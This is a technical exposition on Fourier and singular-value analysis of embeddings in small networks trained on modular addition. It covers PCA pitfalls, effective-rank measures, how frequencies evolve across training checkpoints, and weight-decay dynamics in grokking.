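A recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, shows both outcomes. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on addition modulo 113 and found six frequencies throughout the network. The embedding and unembedding matrices each needed 12 singular directions, twice the number of frequencies, to keep accuracy at 100%. In the unembedding, these directions formed six neighbouring pairs, each dominated by one frequency. The embedding's directions did not separate this way, and the first combined frequencies 47 and 29 in a ratio of about 70 to 30 by squared size. In further runs with more training data, the number of frequencies ranged from six to eight, and the rank was always twice that number.

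The Fourier transform of a singular direction's u shows which frequencies the direction contains. The squared coefficients add up to 1 and give each frequency's share. Applying the Fourier transform before the singular value decomposition measures the shape of a circle without mixing frequencies. The two coefficient lists for frequency k, cₖᵀE and sₖᵀE, form the rows of a 2 × d matrix. The squares of this matrix's two singular values add up to Nₖ². Dividing the singular values by √(p/2) gives the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes at frequency k.

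### Why a plot of two principal components hides the circles

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to plot high-dimensional data. PCA on the rows of the embedding gives the same directions as the SVD of the centred matrix. The i-th principal component is the direction vᵢ, and it accounts for a fraction σᵢ² / ‖E‖² of the variance. In a plot of the first two components, the coordinates of the number a are the a-th entries of σ₁u₁ and σ₂u₂.

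If one circle is much larger than the others, its two directions are the first two components, and the plot shows that circle. In the 575-lab run, no frequency dominates. The first two components, with singular values of 6.19 and 6.00, hold 30% of the variance but don't form a circle together. Each number's horizontal position follows one wave or mixture of waves, and its vertical position follows another. The model card describes the result as a blob. Its plots of the embedding at the start of training, after memorisation and after grokking look alike, although the last comes from a network that answers every sum correctly. The companion run at p = 53 also had four comparable frequencies, and its first two components held 29% of the variance.

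The percentages of variance change even when the picture stays the same. In a random 113 × 128 embedding, the first two components would hold only about 6% of the variance.

The Fourier transform of each component explains which plots look circular. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows this for a network trained with the modulus 91. The first two components both had frequency 35, and plotting them against each other gave a circle. The third had frequency 8, so plotting it against the first gave a Lissajous figure, the looping curve drawn by two waves of different frequencies at right angles. The circle had only 13 distinct positions, with seven numbers at each, because 35 and 91 share the factor 7. Numbers can't overlap this way when the modulus is prime.

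Looking beyond the first two components can help. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found ten significant singular values in an embedding for p = 59 and plotted the components in five pairs. The spacing between consecutive numbers in these plots corresponded to their spacing on the circles found with a Fourier transform. But they describe PCA as a loose approximation of the circles and use the Fourier transform for the rest of their analysis.

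The more reliable plot projects the embedding onto the plane spanned by cₖᵀE and sₖᵀE for a single frequency k. In the 575-lab run, these plots showed a clear circle for each of the four frequencies. Between 97.6% and 99.6% of the variation within each plane was at that plane's own frequency, so the other frequencies contributed little.

However, a projection chosen to show a frequency will exaggerate it. The model card gives a baseline of about 50% for the same measure, because a random embedding also has some of every frequency and the plane is chosen to capture the one being measured. Ding and colleagues point out that when d is at least p, even a random embedding can almost always be projected onto some plane in which the numbers form a perfect circle. A circle in such a plot is therefore meaningful only alongside its share of the total or a comparison with shuffled labels.

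### Effective rank

The exact rank of a trained embedding is rarely informative, because leftover noise keeps almost every singular value above zero. Effective rank is a count that gives small singular values little weight. Del Giudice's (2020) tutorial on such measures describes the idea as an equivalent number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance. An embedding with an effective rank of 8 is as spread out, by the chosen formula, as one with exactly eight nonzero singular values, all equal.

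Several formulas are in common use:

- The stable rank is Σσᵢ² / σ₁², the total squared norm divided by the largest squared singular value.
- The participation ratio is (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.
- The entropy-based effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where the qᵢ are the singular values divided by their sum. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced the term for this formula.
- A squared version uses the same formula with qᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ². Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, uses this version for grokking.
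- A threshold count is the number of principal components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%.

The stable rank, the participation ratio, the squared entropy version and the original entropy version all equal m when m singular values are equal and the rest are zero. For any other spectrum, their values increase in that order.

For a random N × n matrix, the participation ratio is about Nn/(N + n + 1). With 113 rows and 128 columns, this is 14,464/242, or about 60. It is well below 113 because the singular values are uneven even before training.

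After training, the eight large singular values of the 575-lab run have squares that sum to about 230 and fourth powers that sum to about 6,870. These eight values alone would have a participation ratio of 7.7, slightly below 8 because they are unequal. Including the remaining 8% of the squared norm raises the sum of squares to about 250 and the participation ratio to 250²/6,870, or about 9.

The other formulas depend more on how the remaining 8% is distributed. The last column of the table assumes it is spread evenly over the other 104 directions.

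| Measure | Random embedding | 575-lab run, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 31 | 6.5 |
| Participation ratio | 60 | 9 |
| Effective rank, squared values | 72 | 13 |
| Effective rank, original version | 95 | 60 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | 72 | 49 |

The same trained embedding can have an effective rank of 9 or 60, depending on the formula. If eight large singular values account for 92% of the sum of squares and the other 8% is spread evenly over the remaining 104, each of those 104 is only 0.44. Together they add up to 46, more than the 43 from the eight large ones, so a formula that uses unsquared singular values gives 60. Squaring makes the small values almost negligible. If the 8% were spread over only ten directions, the unsquared formula would give about 15, and 12 components would be enough to reach 95% of the sum of squares.

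*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 needed an average of 9.6 components to reach 95% of the variance in their embeddings. The count ranged from 7 to 13 across ten runs, so the embeddings must have had little variance outside their main directions.

Percentages of "energy" also depend on whether the singular values are squared before they are added. Rangamani adds them without squaring and reports that the 12 main directions of the recurrent network's embedding contain 85.4% of its energy. If the 12 large values were equal to one another, and the other 101 were too, those 12 directions would contain 99.7% of the embedding's squared norm.

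"Effective rank" refers to different formulas in different papers. Sivasankar uses it for the participation ratio, while Truong uses it for the squared entropy version. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, divide the logarithm of the squared entropy version by log d and apply the result to a network's activations rather than its weights.

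Effective rank also depends on when it is measured, and can be much higher when the network first generalises than at the end of training. Truong measured embeddings for p = 59 at the moment of grokking and again after much longer training. At grokking, the participation ratio was 2.2 times its final value, the stable rank 1.4 to 1.7 times, and the squared entropy version about 2.5 times.

By the Schur–Horn relation, the participation ratio can't exceed twice the reciprocal of the inverse participation ratio of the frequency shares, or roughly two directions for each frequency present. In the 575-lab run, the participation ratio is about 9.1, close to the limit of 9.2, because the embedding's circles are nearly round and lie in nearly separate planes. A random embedding has a participation ratio of 60 and a limit of about 111. Shuffling the trained embedding would leave its participation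 ratio at 9.1 but raise the limit to around 100, because its frequencies would spread out.

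## Following both spectra through a training run

Fourier norms and singular values describe an embedding at a single moment, so researchers compute both at each saved checkpoint to follow them through training.

### Saving checkpoints

The saved version of the main 2023 run has a checkpoint every 100 epochs. Balcells uses a helper function based on ARENA, a course in AI alignment engineering, to load each checkpoint, apply a chosen measure and store the result. 575-lab also saved its two runs every 100 epochs, while *Topological Signatures of Grokking* uses checkpoints 500 steps apart in runs of 60,000 steps.

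Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss the start of training. In 575-lab's p = 113 run, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, after only one checkpoint. The p = 53 run did so at epoch 93, before its first checkpoint. A better schedule saves the weights at the start, every few epochs for the first few hundred epochs, and every 100 epochs after that.

Storage rarely limits how often a training script can save the embedding. For p = 113, the embedding takes up about 58 kilobytes, so saving it at each of 40,000 epochs would take 2.3 gigabytes. Saving only the 56 Fourier norms and 113 singular values would take 27 megabytes. The script can therefore record both spectra at every epoch and save the whole network less often. Testing whether the network uses a direction still requires full checkpoints.

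Gaps between measurements can also hide brief events. *Minor interpretability exploration 1*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeats the 2023 experiment with six activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's input into its output. Its first loss curves skipped epochs. After a reader asked for every epoch, the new plots showed very large spikes in the network that used the SiLU activation function. The spikes also appeared briefly in animations of the networks' internal structure over training. A single odd checkpoint may therefore come from a spike, and the checkpoints on either side will show whether the change persisted.

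### Plotting norms and shares together

Weight decay changes the total size of the weights a great deal during training. Manir and Rupa recorded the root-mean-square size of all the weights in a transformer trained with a weight decay of 1. It fell fivefold, from 0.126 at the start to 0.0254 when the network grokked.

If an embedding shrinks that much while one frequency's share rises from 2% to 20%, a plot of shares shows a tenfold increase, even though the frequency's norm falls by about a third.

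Plotting both spectra along with the total norm is best. Norms are easier to read on a logarithmic axis, where shrinkage at a constant rate is a straight line. With the 2023 settings, weight decay alone removes 0.1% of every weight per epoch, or about 10% between checkpoints 100 epochs apart. If a Fourier norm falls at exactly this rate, the loss gradient has no net effect on its size.

### Following a direction when singular values cross

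The curve for frequency 21 describes the same wave throughout training. Singular values are harder to track because an SVD routine returns them in order of size, and the largest one at epoch 5,000 may belong to a different direction from the largest one at epoch 10,000.

Labelling each direction with its dominant frequency solves most of this problem:

1. At each checkpoint, compute the singular value decomposition of the centred embedding.
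2. Take the Fourier transform of each leading u, the list of positions of the p numbers along that direction.
3. Label the direction with the frequency that has the largest share of the squared coefficients, and record that share.
4. Leave the direction unlabelled if the share is below a cut-off, such as 50%.
5. Plot the singular values against the epoch, with one colour for each label.

The cut-off is needed because every direction has a largest share, even in an untrained network. For p = 113, the largest of the 56 shares in a random direction averages about 8%, so a 50% cut-off is far above chance. A frequency with a clean circle appears as two points of the same colour at each checkpoint.

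The labels are least reliable around a crossing, where two singular values usually approach each other and turn away without meeting while their singular vectors exchange frequencies. For example, if two waves of different frequencies have directions in the embedding space that overlap slightly (a cosine of 0.1), each singular vector is an even mixture of the two when the waves are equally strong. When one wave is 20% stronger, the leading singular vector is already 94% that wave. The mixing is therefore brief if the overlap is small and one frequency clearly overtakes the other, but it can last if the two stay close in strength.

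A second method is to plot the two singular values of each frequency's own 2 × d matrix of cosine and sine coefficients. Each curve then belongs to the same frequency throughout training, so no sorting is needed. These values match the singular values of the whole embedding only when the frequencies occupy orthogonal planes, so a gap between the two sets of curves is a sign that the planes overlap.

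Recording the singular vectors as well as the singular values is useful in other networks too. *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (2024) tracks both through training, with grokking as a test bed, and concludes that their dynamics are closely tied to generalisation. The Fourier labels are specific to tasks like modular addition, where the right basis is known.

### The three phases of the 2023 run

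Nanda and colleagues divided their main run into three phases, followed by a stable period that lasted until epoch 40,000.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Gini coefficient stays roughly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Sum of squared weights falls smoothly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Sum of squared weights falls sharply, Gini coefficient rises sharply |

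The Gini coefficient entries apply to both the embedding and the matrix that connects the neurons to the output scores. The sum of squared weights covers the whole network.

During memorisation, the network fits the training sums without the frequencies it will later use. During circuit formation, it builds the trigonometric method, but its answers to held-out sums remain poor. During cleanup, it removes the remaining memorised solution, and test accuracy rises.

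The loss curves that Balcells plotted from the saved run fit this timing. Training loss fell below one millionth just after epoch 1,000. Test loss began to drop sharply a little before epoch 10,000 and fell below one millionth around epoch 14,000.

The date of memorisation depends on the criterion. In a run with similar settings, 575-lab puts it at epoch 136, when the network reaches 99% accuracy on the training sums. Training loss can keep falling long after that.

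The embedding's Gini coefficient clearly shows the cleanup phase but not the start of circuit formation. Nanda and colleagues identified circuit formation mainly from the loss after removing either the key frequencies or everything else from the network's output. Someone who plotted only the Gini coefficient could easily conclude that nothing happened in the network for 9,000 epochs.

Similarly, *Minor interpretability exploration 1* reports that most of the visible changes in its animations, including those in the Fourier frequencies and the concentration of the singular values, happened quickly, during cleanup. However, this is a judgement by eye, and large, fast changes are much easier to notice in an animation than slow ones. Following each frequency separately shows a different pattern.

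### One run, frequency by frequency

575-lab tracked every frequency through its p = 113 run, in which test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. The table lists the four frequencies that remained at the end. In an untrained embedding, each would have a share of about 1.8%.

| Frequency | Share at epoch 1,000 | Share at the transition | Final share | Purity above 90% from epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
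| 34 | 4.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% | 4,100 |
| 21 | 2.8% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 8,400 |
| 44 | 2.2% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 9,600 |
| 26 | 2.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10,300 |

Purity is the fraction of the variation within a frequency's plane that is at that frequency. When purity is above 90%, a plot of the plane shows a clean circle.

The four circles formed one after another. Frequency 34 had a clean circle by epoch 4,100, almost 6,000 epochs before the network generalised. Its share had been rising steadily since about epoch 100, just before the network finished memorising by 575-lab's criterion. The other three circles became clean between epochs 8,400 and 10,300, the last after test accuracy had passed 90%.

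The order of the four frequencies also changed. Frequency 34 was first at epoch 1,000 but third at the end, while frequency 44 rose from last to second. A plot of sorted singular values would not show this change, because each curve follows a rank and can switch from one frequency to another. Colouring the values by frequency would make the change visible.

Purity at all four frequencies dipped below the baseline of about 50% before rising, and at frequency 44 it fell to 35.9%. 575-lab concludes that early training disorders these planes before organising them.

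A random embedding with p = 113 and d = 128 has an expected purity of 256/476, or 54%, because the two waves at the chosen frequency contribute 256 units of squared size to their plane and the 110 other waves contribute 220 in total. At the dip, purity is 35.9%, so the other waves contribute 1.8 times as much as frequency 44 does, compared with 0.86 times in the random embedding. This could happen because frequency 44 weakened or because other frequencies grew in directions that overlapped its plane. Purity alone cannot distinguish the two, but a plot of the Fourier norm could.

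### What summary measures would show for the same run

The shares allow an estimate of how single-number summaries would behave in this run. The values in the table are based on an assumed equal split of the remaining squared norm among the 52 other frequencies. An equal split gives the lowest possible Gini coefficient and the highest possible limit on the participation ratio of the singular values, which counts the directions in use.

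| Time | Combined share of the four | Gini coefficient of the norms, at least | Participation ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1,000 | 12% | 0.02 | 106 |
| Transition | 54% | 0.16 | 25 |
| End | 92% | 0.41 | 9.2 |

When test accuracy passed 90%, the combined share had completed just over half of its rise since epoch 1,000, while the estimated Gini coefficient had completed only about a third. The broad background keeps the Gini coefficient low, which helps explain why its curve can look flat while circles are forming.

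The upper limit for epoch 1,000 is not informative, since even a random embedding has a participation ratio of only about 60. At the transition, the ratio was at most 25, so the singular values were already much more concentrated than in a random embedding. The ratio then fell further, to a final value of about 9.

### Frequencies that appeared and disappeared

Two other frequencies grew and then almost vanished. Frequency 6 reached a share of 2.8% by epoch 9,000 but had fallen to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. Frequency 25 had a share of 7% at epoch 12,000, almost as much as frequency 26 had at the transition, before it declined too.

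Neither was an ordinary fluctuation, because the largest share in a random embedding is usually about 2.2%. When frequency 25 had a 7% share, the network was already answering over 90% of the held-out sums correctly. An embedding measured soon after grokking can therefore contain a frequency that disappears by the end of training.

Frequency 6 also shows that a frequency's early share doesn't reliably predict whether it will survive. Its share peaked at 2.8%, higher than the shares of frequencies 44 and 26 at epoch 1,000, yet those two survived.

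The shares and purities at epochs 15,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 differed only by noise, so the embedding's structure stayed the same for the last 25,000 epochs (62% of the run). Only a few checkpoints are needed from this period, to confirm that the spectrum has settled.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

575-lab's earlier p = 113 network kept five frequencies (34, 6, 44, 21 and 26) instead of the published run's four, even though both runs used the same settings, data split and random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights. The earlier network's embedding was spread more thinly over its frequencies, and its circles were slightly less pure. Its final test accuracy was 99.84%, or about 14 errors on the 8,939 held-out sums, while the published run made none.

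575-lab attributes the difference to rounding. A graphics processor can add the same numbers in a different order from one session to the next, which changes the last digits of the result. Over 40,000 steps, training can amplify these differences until the networks settle on different solutions.

575-lab correctly concludes that the seed does not determine the number or identity of the frequencies, but the two runs overlap heavily. All four frequencies in the published run are among the five in the earlier run, and the fifth, frequency 6, grew and then disappeared in the published run. If each run's frequencies were drawn independently at random from the 56, the chance that all four would be among the other run's five would be about 1 in 73,000.

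The starting weights and the choice of training sums therefore seem to narrow the candidate frequencies to a small group, and rounding can then determine whether a weak one survives. The two runs shared both, so we can't tell from them which matters more. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds, and the frequencies those networks kept overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

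One run is not enough to establish how many frequencies a set-up produces. Repeats should use different seeds and, ideally, also repeat one seed to measure the effect of rounding.

### Transformers and multilayer perceptrons

Manir and Rupa compared the embedding of a transformer with those of two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention and add the embeddings of the two numbers before the first layer. The modulus was 97. One MLP used the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, and the other used GELU, a smoother alternative. After each network grokked, they measured how much of the embedding's energy, or squared size, was in its five strongest frequencies.

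| Network | Five strongest frequencies | Combined share | Grokking delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 | 98.5% | 12,000 |
| MLP with GELU | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 | 74.7% | 26,000 |
| MLP with ReLU | 6, 7, 11, 16, 21 | 75.6% | 80,000 |

All three embeddings are far more concentrated than a random one, where any five of the 48 nonzero frequencies would hold about 10% of the energy. The transformer's five listed frequencies include frequency 0, the constant part, so only four are waves. Subtracting the mean row would remove the constant part but probably not change the comparison, because the four waves' share of the remaining energy would fall to 75% only if the constant part held 94% of the total.

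Manir and Rupa suggest that attention itself encourages a sparse spectrum. Their experiment can't establish this, because the networks were also trained differently. The transformer used AdamW with a weight decay of 5, while the MLPs used stochastic gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.001. They also trained each network only once. Manir and Rupa also find that differences in optimiser and regularisation explain much of the apparent gap in grokking speed between architectures, and these differences could likewise explain much of the difference in sparsity.

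The stage of training is another possible explanation. In the 575-lab run, the four main frequencies rose from 54% to 92% of the embedding after the network had begun to generalise. A value of 75% could therefore come from an MLP that would keep a broad spectrum indefinitely or from one still in cleanup. Measuring the share at several checkpoints after grokking would distinguish between the two.

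The two MLPs share frequencies 6 and 21, which Manir and Rupa take as a hint of a common solution. Two random lists of five frequencies would share at least two about 8% of the time, so the evidence is weak. Both networks also used seed 0. If that gave them the same starting embedding, it could explain the overlap, as it may in 575-lab's repeated run.

The similar totals for GELU and ReLU suggest that the activation function has little effect on the final concentration, even though the ReLU network took about three times as long to grok. *Minor interpretability exploration 1* also found that a transformer grokked faster with GELU, but it describes the singular values as "tighter" than with ReLU. Both findings could hold, because singular values can be more concentrated even if the frequency shares don't change.

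*Topological Signatures of Grokking* reports the same pattern with a larger modulus (p = 197), a deeper network (a two-layer transformer) and a weight decay of only 0.1. In a representative run trained on 30% of the sums, the embedding's Fourier spectrum started spread out and gradually concentrated on a few frequencies. Networks trained on this amount of data generalised between about steps 15,000 and 20,000.

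The same study compares architectures more fairly, because its transformers and MLPs shared an optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. It compares how prominent the loops in the embedding are, rather than frequency shares. The method, persistent homology, connects points within a certain distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. A loop's persistence is the range of distances over which it stays open.

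At p = 197, the highest persistence of any loop in the embedding started at about 0.08 in both architectures and rose to 0.20–0.25 in the transformers and 0.29–0.35 in the MLPs. By this measure, the MLPs had the clearer circular structure, which counts against the idea that a well-organised embedding requires attention. But persistence depends on how several circles combine in space, so a more prominent loop does not imply that the top five frequencies have a larger share.

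## Why a few frequencies grow and the other directions shrink

Each training step changes the embedding in two ways. The gradient of the training loss strengthens whatever helps the network fit the training sums, and weight decay shrinks everything. The training settings fix the rate of decay exactly, so we can calculate how quickly a direction would disappear if the gradient didn't maintain it.

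### The two parts of an AdamW step

AdamW updates each weight θ as follows:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. AdamW keeps running averages of the weight's recent gradients, m, and of their squares, v. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The first term is the decay and the second is the gradient term.

The 2023 settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, shrink the embedding by 0.1% per step through weight decay. The table shows how much of the embedding remains along a direction where the gradient term contributes nothing.

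| Steps without a gradient | Norm remaining | Squared norm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 82% |
| 693 | 50% | 25% |
| 4,600 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 8,000 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |

Each weight is therefore a sum of past gradient terms, with older ones counting for less. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) note in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that the weights average the updates of about the last 1/(ηλ) steps, here 1,000. By epoch 9,400, each weight's random starting value would have shrunk to less than 0.01% of its original size.

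### What shrinking during cleanup implies

In the main 2023 run, circuit formation lasted 8,000 epochs and cleanup lasted 4,600. A direction that had been idle from the start would have fallen to 0.03% of its size during circuit formation alone, so it would no longer be visible when cleanup began at epoch 9,400. If a direction was still large then, the training loss was probably keeping it from shrinking.

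Suppose such a direction then shrinks to about 1% of its size by epoch 14,000. Weight decay alone would shrink it at that rate, so the gradient is no longer maintaining it. It is more likely that the network used the direction and then stopped using it than that it never used it. This fits the account of Nanda and colleagues, who attribute cleanup to weight decay.

If a norm falls more slowly than it would under weight decay alone, the gradient is partly offsetting the decay, and if it falls faster, the gradient is also shrinking it.

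Weight decay alone shrinks squared weights about twice as fast as the weights themselves. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained ten one-layer transformers for p = 97 with the same learning rate and weight decay. After memorisation, the sum of squared weights fell towards a constant level, and its distance from that level shrank by about 0.14% per step. They compare this with 0.1% and conclude that AdamW amplifies the decay. But 0.1% is the rate for the weights themselves, and decay alone would shrink their squares by 0.2% per step. The weights shrank more slowly than that, so the gradient was probably still offsetting part of the decay.

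### How Adam can keep an unimportant direction alive

Dividing by √v largely cancels the size of the gradient. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 whether the gradient is 0.1 or 0.00001. The gradient term then balances the decay when the weight's size is about 1/λ, which equals 1 here and is large for these networks. A tiny but steady gradient can therefore keep weight decay from removing a direction that barely affects the loss.

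Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such rescaling. When Truong and colleagues tried it with the same learning rate and weight decay, the gradients were too weak to counteract the decay. The sum of squared weights fell to about 0.00003, and the network never memorised the training sums.

Randomly fluctuating gradients can also keep weights from vanishing under Adam. If the rescaled gradient has a typical size of 1 and a random sign, each step adds η² to the weight's variance, and weight decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of it. These effects balance at a variance of η/(2λ), which gives a typical weight size of 0.022.

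This effect may explain the background in the p = 113 run from 575-lab. About 8% of the embedding's squared norm stayed outside the four main frequencies from epoch 15,000 to epoch 40,000, although decay alone would have reduced that background by a factor of more than ten billion. Spread evenly over the other 52 frequencies, it corresponds to Fourier coefficients of about 0.04, the same order of magnitude as the estimate of 0.022. Small steady gradients could also explain the background.

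Adam rescales each entry of the embedding separately, so a direction with no gradient of its own can still move because of gradients in other directions. For example, suppose the gradient for two columns is (0.3, −0.3), which has no component along (1, 1). If √v is 0.3 for the first column and 0.6 for the second, the rescaled gradient is (1, −0.5), which does have a component along (1, 1). This effect disappears only when the gradients are far below ε.

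If a direction shrinks at the full rate of weight decay, the gradient is no longer maintaining it. Persistence is weaker evidence, because a direction that persists may be useful, almost useless or simply noisy.

### Why the gradient acts on waves

The decay shrinks every pattern in the embedding by the same proportion, so the gradient must be what makes waves outgrow the other patterns. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect from the training data. It studies a network with one hidden layer in which each neuron has one list of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the answers. While these weights are small, the gradient depends mainly on simple statistics of the data.

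For a fixed first number, every answer is equally common as the second number varies, so the first number alone gives no information about the answer. The useful statistic is which second number goes with which answer. If the first number is 3, then a second number of 0 gives the answer 3, 1 gives 4, and so on. Written as a matrix, this pairing is a shift by three places.

Shifting by three places and then five gives the same result as shifting by five and then three. Because all the shift matrices commute, they share eigenvectors, the patterns that a matrix only multiplies by a number. Applying a one-place shift p times returns any pattern to its start, so the number for a one-place shift must equal 1 when raised to the power p. The patterns that satisfy this condition are the complex waves exp(2πika/p), which combine the cosine and sine of frequency k. Shifting a wave changes its phase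 but not its frequency, so the gradient at each frequency depends only on the weights at that frequency.

This separation is exact only in the leading terms of the gradient, and only when the training set contains every sum with its correct label. When sums are missing or mislabelled, the frequencies interact. Wang and colleagues show that the resulting error averages to zero and that the bound on its variance rises with the proportion of missing or mislabelled sums.

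He and colleagues reach the same separation by writing the weights as waves from the start. While the weights are small, the network spreads its probability almost evenly over the answers, and each neuron's gradient depends only on that neuron's own weights. Within each neuron, different frequencies don't interact because the waves are orthogonal over the p numbers. The derivation from data statistics also gives a reason for choosing waves.

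### The race between frequencies in one neuron

He and colleagues give each neuron the same input weights for both numbers. At frequency k, the input weights contain a wave of height α and phase φ, and the output weights contain a wave of height β and phase ψ. The theory assumes that the neuron squares its input, which doubles the phase, so the two layers cooperate best when ψ = 2φ. The misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. Early in training, these quantities follow three equations:

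dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

(The last equation in He and colleagues has a minus sign before α²/β, but their separate equations for the two phases give a plus.)

The third equation reduces the misalignment D towards zero. The first two make the waves grow when D is less than a quarter of a cycle in either direction and shrink when it is more. The growth of a frequency that starts badly aligned is delayed while its phases move into alignment.

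A wave's size affects how fast it grows because the growth rates contain products of α and β. Once the phases align, α approaches √2 β, and the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ². Unlike exponential growth, this equation would take β to infinity in a finite time. If one wave starts 10% larger than another and both are aligned, the smaller wave has grown only elevenfold when the larger one reaches infinity. In a real network, the approximation fails before that point, but one frequency can be far ahead by then.

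He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine the winner. During this stage the frequencies don't hold one another back, and the losers are simply slower. The evidence for the different parts of the account varies in strength:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it | Proof for early training |
| The phases of the two layers align | Proof for a simplified version of the equations |
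| With equal starting sizes, the best-aligned frequency wins | Proof that this happens with high probability |
| A larger starting size helps a frequency win | Numerical experiments |
| Weight decay removes the losing frequencies | Observation of a training run |

The proofs assume a squaring activation, small starting weights, training on every sum, no weight decay, and plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Adam should weaken the advantage of a larger wave, since its steps depend much less on the size of the gradient. But the networks that He and colleagues trained with AdamW and ReLU also ended up with one frequency per neuron.

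With ReLU, a neuron at one frequency also receives weak gradients at multiples of that frequency. For the input weights, these are the odd multiples, and He et al. report that the gradient is about 1/9 as strong as the main one at the third multiple and about 1/25 as strong at the fifth. A weak peak in a spectrum may therefore be a by-product of a strong one.

Leakage from frequency 14 could not produce the wave that Nanda and colleagues found at frequency 42 in the main 2023 network, even though both are key frequencies and 42 is three times 14. In the neurons' combined output, the wave at 42 was stronger than the wave at 14, with heights of about 67 and 44. With five key frequencies out of 56, a multiple like this is also fairly likely to occur by chance, at roughly 30%.

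### Weight decay as a threshold

Wang and colleagues include weight decay in their equations. Let u, v and w be complex numbers that give the height and phase of a neuron's waves at one frequency, for the first number, the second number and the answer. Then

du/dt = C w v̄ − λu

dv/dt = C w ū − λv

dw/dt = C u v − λw

where C is a positive constant and the bar reverses a number's phase. If u = v and λ = 0, these equations match those of He and colleagues apart from constant factors.

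In the simplest case, three aligned waves have the same height x, and dx/dt = Cx² − λx. The waves grow if x starts above λ/C and shrink toward zero if it starts below.

For other starting values, Wang and colleagues compare C/λ with s, the time a frequency would take to diverge if C were 1 and there were no decay. Factoring the decay out of the equations leaves the system without decay, but in a rescaled time that advances more and more slowly and never exceeds C/λ. A frequency therefore diverges only if s is less than C/λ, and the frequency with the smallest s becomes dominant. Stronger decay lowers C/λ, so fewer frequencies and fewer neurons survive.

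Their experiments fit this explanation. They trained on 80% of the sums and gave a tenth of these random labels. With no weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels and answered none of the test sums correctly. With λ = 0.0001, it fitted all the training labels, including the random ones, and generalised to the test sums. With λ = 0.0005, it still generalised but forgot the random labels, and with λ = 0.001 it failed to converge. Most neurons shrank towards zero. The few that grew were concentrated on one frequency, and most of their growth came from the correctly labelled sums.

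These results don't isolate the threshold, though, because any explanation in which decay penalises memorising more heavily would predict a similar sequence. A more specific test would be to calculate s for each neuron from its starting weights and check whether it predicts which neurons survive.

He et al. observed the pruning in a network for p = 23, trained on 75% of the sums with a weight decay of 2. When memorisation ended at about step 2,200, each neuron already had a leading frequency and noise at the others. As the noise faded, test accuracy rose from about 70% to about 95% by step 10,000. The starting accuracy was that high because the network treats a + b and b + a identically, so it correctly answered any test sum whose mirror image was in the training set.

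The average norm of the weights grew during this pruning, so decay can remove weak frequencies while the strong ones are still growing. In the 2023 run, by contrast, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation. Decay was also slower here than in that run. He and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.0001 for their experiments. At that rate, an unsupported frequency takes about 3,470 steps to halve and would still have 21% of its size after the 7,800 steps between memorisation and step 10,000.

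### From one frequency per neuron to a few per network

Competition between frequencies within each neuron explains why a neuron ends up with one frequency, but not why a network ends up with five. If each neuron's frequency is independent of the others', a large network should use every frequency, as He and colleagues found with 512 neurons and 11 frequencies.

The 2023 transformer also has 512 neurons, and there are 56 frequencies for p = 113. If each neuron's frequency were independent of the others and equally likely to be any of the 56, each frequency would have about nine neurons, and the chance that at least one frequency had none would be about 0.6%. The actual network used only five frequencies, so its neurons' frequencies can't have been independent.

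The shared embedding is a likely reason. In the network of He and colleagues, each neuron has its own weight for every number, whereas all the neurons in the transformer receive the numbers through the same embedding matrix. A frequency that is slightly stronger in the embedding therefore starts with an advantage in every neuron, and the gradients from each neuron that uses it strengthen it further. The proofs described above do not cover this case, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

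### Why weight decay favours few directions

Weight decay also influences which directions grow and which shrink when a model multiplies several matrices together. Apart from the nonlinear steps, later layers multiply the embedding by more matrices, and the loss depends on the products.

Suppose the product of two matrices has a singular value σ along some direction, and the matrices contribute strengths a and b, so that ab = σ. The sum a² + b² is smallest when a = b, where it equals 2σ. Adding these minimums over all directions shows that the smallest total squared norm of the two matrices is twice the sum of the singular values of their product.

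This favors a few large singular values over many small ones. For example, a product with one singular value of 2 and a product with four singular values of 1 both have a squared norm of 4, but the underlying matrices need a total squared norm of at least 4 in the first case and 8 in the second.

The same preference appears during training. Let g be the strength with which the gradient favours a larger product along one direction. Then

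da/dt = gb − λa

db/dt = ga − λb

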